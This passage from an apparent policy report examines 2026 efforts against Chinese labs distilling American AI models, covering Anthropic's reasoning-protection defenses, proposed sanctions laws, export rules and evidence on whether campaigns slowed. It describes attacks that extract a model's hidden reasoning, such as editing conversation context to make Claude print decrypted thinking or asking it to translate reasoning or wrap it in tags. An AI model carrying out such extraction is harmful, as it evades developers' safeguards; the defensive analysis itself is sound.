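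Watermarks are still the closest of these methods to the "remediation" Kratsios promised, because evidence from the finished student model could support a lawsuit or government penalty. Outsiders could also check this evidence, unlike the unpublished records behind most of the accusations so far.

Anthropic has published a more direct measurement of the effect of hiding reasoning. It trained student models on material from Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. A student trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4 percent, compared with 71.8 percent for one trained on summaries, according to Xu (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The student trained on full reasoning solved 43 more problems, but the one trained on summaries still solved 359, so hiding a model's reasoning is unlikely to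 make its answers useless to a competitor.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic announced its new defenses on October 12 in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). They focus on protecting Claude's reasoning. The company had been diverting suspected distillation requests since June, before the September advisory.

One of the new defenses, which Anthropic calls "preserved thinking," closes a loophole in Claude's API. When Claude answers through the API, it returns its reasoning in encrypted "thinking blocks" that the customer cannot read. The customer's software sends these blocks back with the rest of the conversation at each new turn, so that Claude can use its earlier reasoning. But a distiller could edit the part of the conversation that preceded a thinking block to make Claude decrypt the reasoning and print it.

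The API now checks that each thinking block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If a customer has changed any of them, the API returns an error, as Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains. The customer can choose to have the affected blocks removed instead, and Claude then answers without its earlier reasoning. A distiller can still continue the conversation this way, but can't extract the removed reasoning.

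Honest developers also edit conversations. Many replace older messages with a summary when a conversation gets too long, and Anthropic thinks this is probably the most common reason developers will need to change their software. Others add reminders or change the available tools partway through a task. Anthropic has introduced its own features for these purposes. Developers who drop the thinking blocks may pay more, because Claude can need significantly more text to finish the task.

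Anthropic began with new accounts, where it sees the highest concentration of abuse. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the check applies only to API accounts created on or after August 31, 2026. This gives distillers a reason to seek out older accounts, which merchants could sell at a premium. On the newer Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the check covers every API account, which closes this gap. It also applies to accounts on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud platforms.

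On four models, including Fable 5.2, only the account that created a thinking block, or a linked account, can reuse it. Previously, a distiller who lost an account could try to extract the reasoning from its saved conversations through a new account. Older Claude models also cannot read newer models' reasoning, according to Xu. Otherwise, a distiller could take Fable's encrypted reasoning to a model with weaker safeguards.

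Anthropic also uses a classifier, a program that sorts requests, to recognize attempts to extract reasoning. It works in two stages and has blocked requests for Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language or write it inside special tags. Xu reports that its false positive rate is below 0.1 percent. This is far lower than the hypothetical account detector's rate, but the two aren't directly comparable if Anthropic is counting requests rather than accounts. A classifier with a 0.1 percent false positive rate would still block 10,000 out of ten million innocent requests.

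Since September 24, Anthropic has charged for requests blocked by safeguards with a false positive rate below 0.1 percent. It also tightens usage limits on accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning. An honest customer might lose a few cents on a mistaken block, while a distiller who tries thousands of jailbreaks pays for every failure. One objection is that customers are paying for Anthropic's mistakes, but they at least know that a block occurred, which they would not under the agencies' approach.

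Anthropic says early evidence indicates that its methods have cut the data distillers harvest by about 90 to 99 percent. The Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes a narrower claim that distillers extract 10 to 100 times fewer "reasoning tokens." If the figure covers only reasoning, distillers may still be collecting large numbers of ordinary answers. Anthropic also cannot count extraction that it does not detect.

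The defenses have cost Anthropic revenue. Xu reports that the company turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic and closed tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack. Anthropic acknowledged that developers have a financial incentive to do nothing, because distillers are paying customers. This incentive weakens voluntary guidance, particularly for smaller companies that need the income.

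Other developers protect their models' reasoning, as Google did during the 2025 attempt to distill Gemini. OpenAI has withheld its models' raw reasoning since it released o1 in September 2024, partly for competitive reasons. In 2025, it began asking organizations for identity documents before giving them API access to some advanced models. Identity checks make each new account more expensive for a distiller, although a reseller can pay someone else to pass them.

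Anthropic urged other developers, cloud platforms and resellers to build similar defenses, arguing that distillers could otherwise move to a less protected model. The agencies' lists support this concern, since they show all six accused companies collecting answers from more than one American developer.

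## Measures against the companies accused

On penalties, Kratsios's memo promised only to "explore a range of measures" for accountability. By December 2026 the administration had warned foreign governments, accused companies by name and threatened sanctions, but it had announced no penalty against any company for distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) found that as of mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer of open-weight models on the Entity List for distillation. A month later, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging the government to do so.

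| Date in 2026 | Step | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| April 22 | A House committee approves the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | proposal |
| April 24 | The State Department warns other governments and sends a message to Beijing | diplomatic warning |
| July | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raises sanctions and Entity List designations | threat |
| August 5 | Four senators introduce a bill with the same aim | proposal |
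| September 8 | The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six companies | accusation without a penalty |
| November 19 | A Commerce Department rule restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad | restriction in force, with other stated aims |

Z.AI, one of the six accused companies, had been on the Entity List for more than a year when the agencies accused it of distillation. Commerce added the company, then better known as Zhipu, in January 2025 for helping to modernize China's military.

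### Warnings abroad

The State Department acted first. On April 24, it reportedly warned other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax and sent a message to Beijing. Just Security argues that Washington needs other governments' help because some of the networks that supply proxy accounts are outside China. Governments that received the warning could investigate resellers on their own territory, but the warning does not require them to.

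Washington also had other dealings with Beijing that a penalty against a well-known Chinese company could have disrupted, including Trump's visit in May. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures in September. The administration was still willing to risk some friction in November, when it issued new chip restrictions just as Trump was heading to Asia.

### What the Entity List would do to a distiller

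Anyone who wants to send American goods, software or technology to a company on the Entity List needs a license, even when shipping from a third country. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury adds companies by majority vote. It needs specific facts that give reasonable cause to believe a company has acted against American security or foreign policy interests, but not a conviction or a new law. The administration could therefore list DeepSeek or Moonshot at any time.

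But distillers collect answers over the internet, and Commerce has generally treated the use of software on someone else's computers as a service rather than an export. A listing would therefore not clearly forbid Anthropic from answering a listed company's prompts. Anthropic already refuses such customers, and distillers use proxy accounts to avoid being recognized. A listing would matter more later, when the company needs computers to train its student model.

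Even then, a listing would change little for the most important equipment, advanced AI chips. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that exporters have needed a license since November 2023 to send these chips to any company headquartered in China, including its offices abroad. A listing would extend the license requirement to ordinary servers, networking equipment and much else. IAPS argues that it would also warn cloud providers, chip distributors and equipment vendors that dealing with the company carries legal risk.

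Z.AI's case is the nearest thing to a test. If the September accusation is right, the listing did not keep Z.AI away from American models. The Next Web reports that the company has also built a data center that runs only on Chinese chips. Commerce did not list Z.AI for distillation, so Z.AI could not have escaped the penalty by giving up distillation. A listing tied to distillation might be a better incentive if the company believed it could get off the list. Commerce would find it hard to promise removal, because that takes a unanimous vote of the committee.

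A listed company can also try to buy through a subsidiary. In September 2025, Commerce extended the restrictions to any company in which listed parties own at least 50 percent, so suppliers would need licenses to sell to, for example, a Singapore company that a listed laboratory owned 60 percent of. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the part of Commerce that runs the list, then suspended this rule until November 9, 2026, with a possible extension. The suspension was part of a trade truce between Trump and Xi, which suggests that Beijing would also try to bargain over listings for distillation.

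Officials had considered listing Chinese AI laboratories before the July accusation against Moonshot. Axios reported that their concern then was the risk from open-weight models. In July, Bessent cited distillation instead. He wrote that if covert distillation crossed the line into intellectual property theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table." He did not say what would cross that line. AEI's October commentary *Trump Should Crack Down on Chinese AI Distillation* (2026) argues that the administration already has several tools it could use.

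### Blocking sanctions

Blocking sanctions are much more severe. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the president can declare a national emergency over a foreign threat, freeze a company's property in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with it. Most international payments in dollars pass through American banks, so the company would also struggle to trade in dollars with anyone else. Anyone who deliberately violates the sanctions can face up to 20 years in prison.

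Just Security recommends building up to this in stages, starting with Entity List designations and then issuing a new executive order on sanctions. The president could start with lighter measures. The Treasury, for example, already keeps a list of Chinese military-industrial companies whose publicly traded securities Americans may not buy.

Sanctions would probably hurt a laboratory most by cutting off its funding. In July Moonshot was trying to close a funding round at up to $50 billion, and The Next Web wrote that sanctions could keep American money away. Full blocking sanctions are a less believable threat against Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York, because American shareholders would be unable to sell their shares.

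Sanctions would not stop a company from collecting answers either, because a proxy account hides who is paying as well as who is asking. They could also expose the American developer to fines, since the Treasury can penalize a company for unknowingly dealing with a blocked party. Anthropic could therefore violate sanctions by selling subscriptions to a reseller who secretly works for DeepSeek. The Treasury is more lenient toward companies with good controls, so developers would have reason to check customers more carefully. But they might also become less willing to publish how many proxy accounts they had missed.

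### Sanctions for theft of trade secrets

The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 leaves the president less choice. It requires him to report to Congress on foreign companies and individuals that knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft seriously threatens national security, foreign policy or the economy. He must then impose at least five of twelve penalties on each company, unless he waives them in the national interest. The penalties include blocking its property, adding it to the Entity List and barring it from federal contracts. IAPS recommended considering penalties under the act for DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and the people who run them.

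The government would first have to show that distillation takes trade secrets. Federal law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to get such information but allows reverse engineering, which means studying a product to learn how it works. A distiller could argue that it only studied answers that Anthropic sells to the public. The government would have a stronger case over hidden chains of thought, because developers withhold them and distillers use false identities and jailbreaks to get them.

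IAPS proposes that the House bill treat distillation as trade secret theft. That would settle the legal question, but it could make sanctions much harder to avoid. The House bill lets the president decide whether to impose sanctions, while the 2022 act requires them for trade secret theft unless he issues a waiver. If the 2022 act applied, he would lose some of the room to bargain that Just Security considers the main advantage of optional sanctions.

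### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced H.R. 8283 on April 15, a week before the committee's 43–0 vote. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) would have the government identify distillers, publish their names and then decide on penalties. The original text gave the State Department the lead, but according to IAPS, the committee adopted Huizenga's amendment to give it to Commerce.

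| Time after enactment | What the government would do |
|---|---|
| Within 180 days | Assess who has distilled American models, who supplied the accounts and which foreign government bodies helped |
| Within 210 days | Report to Congress, publish guidance on defenses and vote on additions to the Entity List |
| Every year for three years | Update the report to Congress |
| No fixed deadline | Publish the list of attackers and open a confidential channel for companies' reports |
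| At the president's discretion | Block the property of the companies identified |

If the bill became law on the last day of 2026, the assessment would be due in late June 2027 and the Entity List vote in late July. The report to Congress could have a classified annex but would otherwise have to be unclassified, so it could give the public some of the evidence missing from the September advisory. It would also have to identify any government bodies that gave distillers material help, which would be more serious than the "awareness" the agencies attributed to Beijing. Just Security expects the assessment to show how much each laboratory depends on distillation. That would be very useful, but the bill as introduced does not explicitly require it.

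In the original text, the voluntary reporting channel carries information only from AI companies to Commerce. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which analyzes the version the committee approved, says Commerce would also have to share threat information with AI model owners. That would make the memo's promise to share information a legal duty. IAPS found that the bill does not expressly let Commerce pass companies' reports to other agencies, which may need them when deciding on sanctions.

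The bill calls unauthorized distillation a "model extraction attack." The distiller must have extracted a model's capabilities to build or improve another model, and must have done so by getting around access controls, using false or unauthorized credentials, or violating terms that forbid training on the model's outputs. Officials may infer that purpose from signs such as the number of prompts, coordination between accounts and timing that matches another model's development.

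Violating the terms is enough by itself, and the bill sets no minimum number of prompts. The original text covers companies from China, Russia and other countries that the government designates, and any other foreign person who carries out such an attack. A graduate student in Paris who trained a small model on Claude's answers, against Anthropic's terms, could meet the definition. The bill would leave the decision to officials, who would be very unlikely to sanction the student.

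The bill also covers suppliers of accounts, including transfer stations. Under the original text, a foreign reseller is covered if it knowingly gives people in China access to a model whose terms exclude users there, whether or not any of them distills it. If Qian is right about who uses these stations, the government could sanction a reseller that has never served a laboratory. The bill exempts services that do nothing more than disguise a user's location to protect free expression.

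*美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (Ho, 2026), a report for a Taiwanese news service, describes similar concerns. Terms of service are a poor basis for federal sanctions because they are private contracts that differ between companies and can change often. Ho reports a proposal to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. This would still cover the campaigns Anthropic described in February but exclude the student in Paris. Critics also want explicit protection for open-source development and safety research, and a public summary of the evidence against each listed company. A summary could conflict with the bill, which bars officials from publishing a developer's confidential information without its permission, but officials could describe the kind of evidence they have without publishing account records.

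The original text could also leave out some of the companies it seems meant to cover. The public list would include only companies that the assessment finds to have distilled American models "in the past year." The September advisory says DeepSeek's campaign ran from late 2024 to mid-2025, so an assessment completed in 2027 could put DeepSeek on the list only if there were evidence of later activity.

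As introduced, the bill limits the Entity List vote to companies caught distilling after the assessment is complete. If officials finished the assessment on day 180 and voted on day 210, only 30 days of conduct would count. Just Security reads the provision more broadly, as covering every company the assessment identifies, and Congress may have intended that. Limiting the vote to later conduct would at least give companies a chance to stop before facing a penalty. The president's power to impose sanctions would also cover earlier campaigns.

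The bill would not bar federal agencies from using models that distillers build. IAPS wants Congress to add such a ban, with exceptions for research and national security. It also recommends updating the assessment for five years instead of three because AI models change quickly.

Supporters see the bill as a complement to chip controls. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, endorsed it in June, arguing that it closes a loophole that lets China get around those controls by distilling American models. The bill could not close that loophole by itself. It would make distillers eligible for penalties, but officials would still have to impose them, and a penalized company could keep using proxy accounts.

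The bill had not reached the House floor by June, according to Congress Docket's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), and it was still not law when Hansen called for its passage in mid-November. Just Security suggested in the spring that Congress might add it to the annual defense bill, but Huizenga's amendment to the House version, in House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, was about sharing missile technology with Australia and Britain. In the Senate, Schiff and Banks filed a distillation amendment on July 13, which the Congressional Record (2026) prints in full. The amendment contains much the same antitrust exemption as their separate bill, but no penalties for distillers.

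The Senate's version is the BLADE Act. Republican Bill Hagerty introduced it on August 5 with Republican Tim Scott and Democrats Andy Kim and Catherine Cortez Masto, according to *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026), from Hagerty's office. The U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026) went to the Banking Committee, which Scott chairs. His position should make a hearing easier to get.

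### The November chip rule

The administration's strongest restriction on the accused companies in 2026 was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19. The rule deals with the rental of chips abroad, which IAPS had criticized the memo for ignoring.

Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center that they know will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A data center also needs a license if it starts serving such customers later. One that was already serving them must get a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions." Commerce decides each application individually, so the rule is not a complete ban. The rule exempts the recommendation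 systems that online shops and social media companies use.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance," a measure based on a chip's speed and the size of the numbers it works with. Data centers that share work over a network count as one. Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 chips with the same score, or 2.7 times the threshold. A data center below the threshold could therefore still give a laboratory enough computing power to train a small student model, but not to train a model like V3 as quickly as DeepSeek did.

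The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter files reports. Kratsios had accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand.

The rule's summary and statement of purpose do not mention distillation. They warn that foreign governments could use advanced computing to develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks and spread disinformation. They also list "algorithmic theft", but as something that computing power makes possible, not as a reason to penalize distillers. The press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), does not mention distillation either. It states that the Treasury and the National Security Council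 wrote the rule. Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive.

A distiller needs chips to train a student model but very few to collect answers, because the American developer's computers generate them. The rule therefore makes it harder to train on the answers but not to collect them. It also applies to every large Chinese customer, whether or not that customer has distilled anything, so it gives companies no reason to stop distilling.

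### Costs to American companies

Industry groups have objected that the House bill would burden cloud providers, a concern Just Security considers legitimate. After an Entity List designation, cloud companies, resellers of model access and websites that host models would have to check whether their customers are listed or owned by a listed party. Blocking sanctions would add checks on payments, hosting and licensing. The chip rule already requires data centers to investigate who owns their customers, and Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest. The firm also calls some of the rule's claims about earlier rentals to Chinese companies legally "contestable." Companies have until January 19, 2027, to submit comments.

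The Congressional Budget Office expects the House bill to affect few people or businesses, so it puts the cost to companies well below $214 million a year, the threshold at which federal law treats a mandate on businesses as expensive. The government would spend about $35 million through 2031, including pay for five more employees. The estimate of company costs is reasonable if officials penalize a few small laboratories and resellers, but it would probably be too low if they blocked Alibaba, which has far more American customers, suppliers and investors.

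Measures against Chinese AI companies could also affect American companies that build products on their models. Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the programming tool Cursor, acknowledged that its latest product was based on an open-weight Moonshot model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Administration Vows Crackdown on Chinese Companies 'Exploiting' AI Models*. Adding Moonshot to the Entity List would not stop Anysphere from using weights it had already downloaded, since the list restricts what Americans send to a company, not what they receive from it. But Anysphere would need to be more careful about sending software or unpublished technical information to Moonshot.

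Blocking sanctions would be riskier for Anysphere. It could no longer pay Moonshot, and lawyers would have to decide whether using the model under Moonshot's license counts as dealing in Moonshot's property. Anysphere might have a defense, because the emergency powers law does not let the president restrict imports of "information or informational materials." In 2020 a federal judge relied partly on that exception to block restrictions on TikTok, but it is uncertain whether courts would apply it to model weights.

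Just Security responds to these objections by recommending carefully designed penalties. The Treasury could issue a general license, which permits a type of transaction for everyone, so that Americans could keep using models that a blocked company had already released. It could also give businesses several months to end their contracts. These exceptions would protect American companies without weakening the sanctions much, because Moonshot earns nothing when someone runs a free copy of its model on their own computers. They would need to exclude paid licenses and services, or Moonshot could keep earning money from American customers.

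Huang, who was still running Nvidia in July, opposed any exclusion of Chinese AI. He called open models such as Kimi "excellent" and argued that excluding China would only push it to build its own chips and software. He had an obvious commercial interest in selling to China, but Z.AI's all-Chinese data center is an example of what he described. It is weaker evidence against penalties for distillation, because Z.AI was responding to a listing over military ties and to chip controls. A company that loses access to American chips can buy Chinese ones, but if it also loses access to Claude's answers, it has to produce that training data itself or find another model to distill.

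## Whether the campaigns have slowed

Public evidence since April 2026 does not show that distillers made fewer attempts on American models. It does suggest that by autumn they were getting less from some attempts, and that this helped delay one Chinese developer's next major model. American companies' own defenses are the most likely cause. No published evidence shows that the information sharing Kratsios promised contributed. Of the delays Chinese developers now fear, the longest would come from losing access to chips.

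### Attempts

Anthropic's counts of distillation exchanges rose during 2026. In February it attributed 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the figure was more than 23 million by September. Anthropic also attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July, just after the memo, to Alibaba, which is more than nine times its February total for all three companies.

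These figures are a poor measure of growth because the counts cover different periods and Anthropic may have become better at recognizing distillers. But Alibaba's campaign was too large to be consistent with distillers backing off after Kratsios accused them. The counts also predate the defenses Anthropic announced in October, so they cannot show whether attempts fell afterward.

Press reports in the autumn described distillers changing targets. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, and in October The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot were relying on it. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) reported that the two labs used its outputs to train newer models after Anthropic tightened its safeguards. On November 26, Reuters reported that Moonshot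 had begun distilling models from Google and Meta because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to copy. The September advisory had not listed Meta as a target.

Anthropic could therefore see fewer attempts while the total across all American developers stayed the same or grew. Shared information should help most with this kind of switch. Google and Meta belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so OpenAI could have passed them indicators from Moonshot's accounts before Moonshot targeted them. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI did so.

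Distillers can collect training data without sending a model new requests, by buying records of other people's conversations with it. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this harder to stop than direct extraction. If account checks push distillers toward buying such records from transfer stations, the number of suspicious requests will fall more than the amount of training data they obtain does.

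The Reuters investigation of November 17, which AsiaOne published, covers more than campaigns by leading laboratories. Its reporters concluded from papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry, where companies build software to automate it and specialist workers prepare the training material. In one example from February 2026, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several AI agents on a programming problem, then used the plans to train a smaller model to organize such work itself.

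An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that military researchers had trained Chinese systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026).

These investigations are good evidence of demand but weak evidence of what has changed since April. The papers with known dates that Reuters described in November all appeared before the memo, and papers usually come out months after the work is done. Several of the projects were also small. A team that collects 5,000 answers from one model does not need thousands of proxy accounts, and better account checks might never detect it.

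Reuters also found little sign that Beijing would reduce the demand. Government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for Chinese manufacturers, though they do not tell companies to distill American models. In July, Commerce Department officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official.

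### What distillers still obtain

Anthropic estimates that its own defenses cut what distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 26, 2026), a person familiar with Moonshot said that safeguards had slowed its work, and another source said that increasingly effective safeguards were part of the reason Z.AI's model was late.

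The accounts from people close to a Chinese laboratory are more persuasive because they have no obvious reason to advertise Anthropic's success, and their complaints about the safeguards concede that the laboratory was distilling. However, a team whose model is late may prefer to blame American safeguards rather than its own mistakes, and neither source gave a figure.

The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reported in November that American developers and the US government were clamping down on methods Chinese companies had long relied on. *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter that summarizes the article, says the American developers began policing much more aggressively in September. Chinese researchers told The Information that the GPT-6 and Claude Fable models now put a kind of statistical fingerprint in their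 text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts.

If the researchers are right, American developers are already using a form of the response alteration the agencies recommended. The agencies wanted developers to keep it secret, but these distillers have noticed it. The researchers could also be mistaken, since every model gives some poor answers and a distiller who expects sabotage will tend to see it.

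Moonshot's move to Google and Meta is better evidence because it is an action by the company rather than an insider's belief. A distiller has little reason to abandon a source that still works well. But the person who described the move also attributed it to Google's and Meta's latest models having become attractive substitutes. If training on their outputs works nearly as well as training on Claude's, Moonshot has lost little besides the time spent switching.

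### Delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

Z.AI planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed that date. The delay Reuters reported at Moonshot has not happened yet.

| | Z.AI | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|
| Next flagship | GLM-5.5 | Kimi K4 |
| Position in late November | past its planned release month | not yet due |
| Effect of safeguards, according to insiders | part of the reason for the delay | slower work |
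| Possible effect of the chip rule | release in early 2027 or later | release around mid-2027 if all overseas access ends |

Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major models. It released Kimi K3 in mid-July, so K4 would normally arrive around January 2027. The company expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing entirely. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that all of these claims come from insiders.

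GLM-5.5 may also be late for ordinary reasons. It has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the 750-billion-parameter model behind Z.AI's last release, and developers often miss deadlines when they scale up that far. Reuters' source said safeguards were partly responsible for the delay but did not say how much time they added.

In the meantime, Z.AI is selling GLM-5.4, which it released on November 23. The company says the model's new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. Z.AI has an interest in making that claim, but outsiders can test it. If it is true, customers lose little by waiting for GLM-5.5.

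The Information's "dire future" is a forecast that reflects the mood among Chinese developers, one of whom said that he and many colleagues were thinking of leaving AI training. Parekh, who relays the remark, warns against treating it as conclusive, since Chinese laboratories have often responded to shortages by becoming more efficient.

### The gap with American models

If the campaigns had slowed enough to hurt Chinese models, those models should eventually fall further behind American ones. There was no clear sign of this by early December. When DeepSeek released V4 in April, it estimated that the model was three to six months behind the best in the world, according to Daily AI Bites' *US-China AI War Escalates*. In October, DeepSeek researchers gave a similar estimate of the gap between the best American and Chinese models, according to Parekh.

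Kimi K3 came out between those two estimates and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. One strong coding result does not establish the claim in the title of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than two months later. The apparent gap between Chinese and American models depends a good deal on whether an American company has just released a new one.

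The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. A gap of eight or nine months next spring would look alarming compared with DeepSeek's estimates, but it would be within that range.

Chinese developers also kept releasing models after the safeguards tightened. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, and on December 3 it led all open-weight models on an index compiled by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Most of its open-weight competitors are also Chinese and faced the same safeguards, so its lead does not show that the safeguards failed. Collecting data, training a model and releasing it also takes months, so any damage from defenses introduced in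 September and October would appear mainly in models released in 2027.

### Chips, company defenses and federal help

Moonshot's forecast concerns the loss of rented computers, so it is not evidence that account checks or information sharing worked. According to Parekh, the vast majority of Moonshot's access to Nvidia chips came through data centers outside China, and that access was vital to training K3. The company has since dropped a planned $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips at a data center in Indonesia. It is looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, Constantin reports.

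Even the chip shortage has several causes. Washington's crackdown on smuggling about a year ago made renting chips abroad more popular, and the November rule then restricted renting. Nvidia announced on November 17 that it was halting all sales to China, while Beijing has been blocking imports of Nvidia's chips to favor domestic ones. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) expect the American restrictions to limit access in the short term and give Beijing another reason to speed up its own chip development.

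Z.AI's delay is more informative about safeguards, because GLM-5.5 was due in the month the chip rule took effect, and a model of that size would normally have been well into training by then. Z.AI has also partly switched on its own data center, which uses Chinese chips. But it still relies on some foreign computing, which is why the new rule threatens to delay GLM-5.5 further.

Separating the companies' defenses from the government's help is even harder. The companies began policing much more strictly in September, the month the agencies published their advisory. But Anthropic had been diverting suspected distillation requests since June, and its check on reasoning blocks applies to accounts opened from August 31, eight days before the advisory. The public advisory cannot have prompted either measure. A confidential briefing could have, but neither Anthropic nor the government has described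 one. OpenAI's decisions are harder to date, so the advisory may have influenced them.

Anthropic probably has the data to measure the effect of its check, because the check exempts older accounts on several models. Chip shortages and federal warnings should affect distillers using older and newer accounts alike. If accounts opened in the first week of September yielded far less hidden reasoning than those opened in the last week of August, the check would be the likely reason. Anthropic would have to allow for distillers who moved to older accounts, because that shift would make the difference look larger than the real reduction.

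To isolate the effect of chips, researchers could compare laboratories that depend on foreign computing to different degrees. Suppose two laboratories rely equally on Claude's answers, but one rents its chips abroad and the other has enough Chinese chips. If the first releases its next model six months late and the second two months late, safeguards could explain two months of the first laboratory's delay and chips the other four. With so few laboratories, though, one failed training run could produce the same difference.

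To judge the federal promise to share information, outsiders would need to know how many accounts each warning listed, how many of those the developer had already flagged, and how many answers the accounts had collected before the developer closed them. For example, if the FBI gave a developer a list of 500 suspicious accounts and the developer had already flagged 450 of them, the list would add 50 accounts, and perhaps some confidence about the rest. An agency could publish totals without revealing its sources or the developer's customers.

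Developers would also need to count attempts consistently. If each company ran the same detector over its stored traffic from January to December, a rise in the total would no longer reflect better detection. The companies would have to publish a combined figure, since Moonshot's move from OpenAI to Google would otherwise look like a success at one company and a new campaign at the other. In 2027, a fall in the combined figure would not by itself show that the defenses work, because laboratories that lose their rented chips have less capacity to train on American models' answers and may therefore collect fewer of them.

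### How much distillation contributes

The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' development. Santage's *NSA Names Six Chinese AI Labs Distilling US Frontier Models* (2026) summarizes the officials' argument as economic: distillation lets Chinese developers close the gap without paying for the research. Several researchers think this view gives the companies too little credit.

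Fudan University points to DeepSeek's published methods for making models cheaper to run, such as sparse attention, in which a model considers only selected parts of a long text at each step. A distiller cannot learn how to build such a system from Claude's answers, which do not reveal how Claude works inside. This argument is sound on efficiency but less helpful for judging how much of a model's skill at programming or mathematics came from American models' answers, which is the main complaint of the agencies and the companies.

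The same essay, published in May, predicted that American measures could suddenly raise costs in the late stages of training and cause a shortage of high-quality synthetic data (training material written by models). The delays reported in November fit that prediction. They also suggest that distillation matters more than the rest of Fudan's argument implies, since losing this data would not delay a company that hardly used it.

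An expert quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) argued in July that distillation has become less important as Chinese models approach the frontier and developers rely more on reinforcement learning. If distillation were enough, he said, everyone could catch up with K3 or Z.AI's GLM by training on their answers, and nobody has. Distillers have better access to GLM than to Claude, since anyone can download it and generate as many answers as they like without a proxy account. But his argument only covers imitating answers, and some of the campaigns used Claude to grade the answers of the model being trained, so their reinforcement learning depended partly on Claude.

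K3's coding results led Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the AI evaluation company Arena, to tell The Information that K3 was the first model to challenge the view that Chinese laboratories advance simply by learning from American ones. A model trained only to imitate Fable 5 would be unlikely to beat it. However, a developer can combine the best answers of several models and then improve on them with reinforcement learning, so K3 could have gained much of its ability from distillation and still beaten each model it learned from.

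DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 has some of the few controlled measurements, taken on the AIME, an American mathematics competition. DeepSeek first trained a version of its large V3 model by reinforcement learning alone, without any worked solutions from a teacher. Its score rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. The researchers then compared two ways of training a much smaller model from Alibaba:

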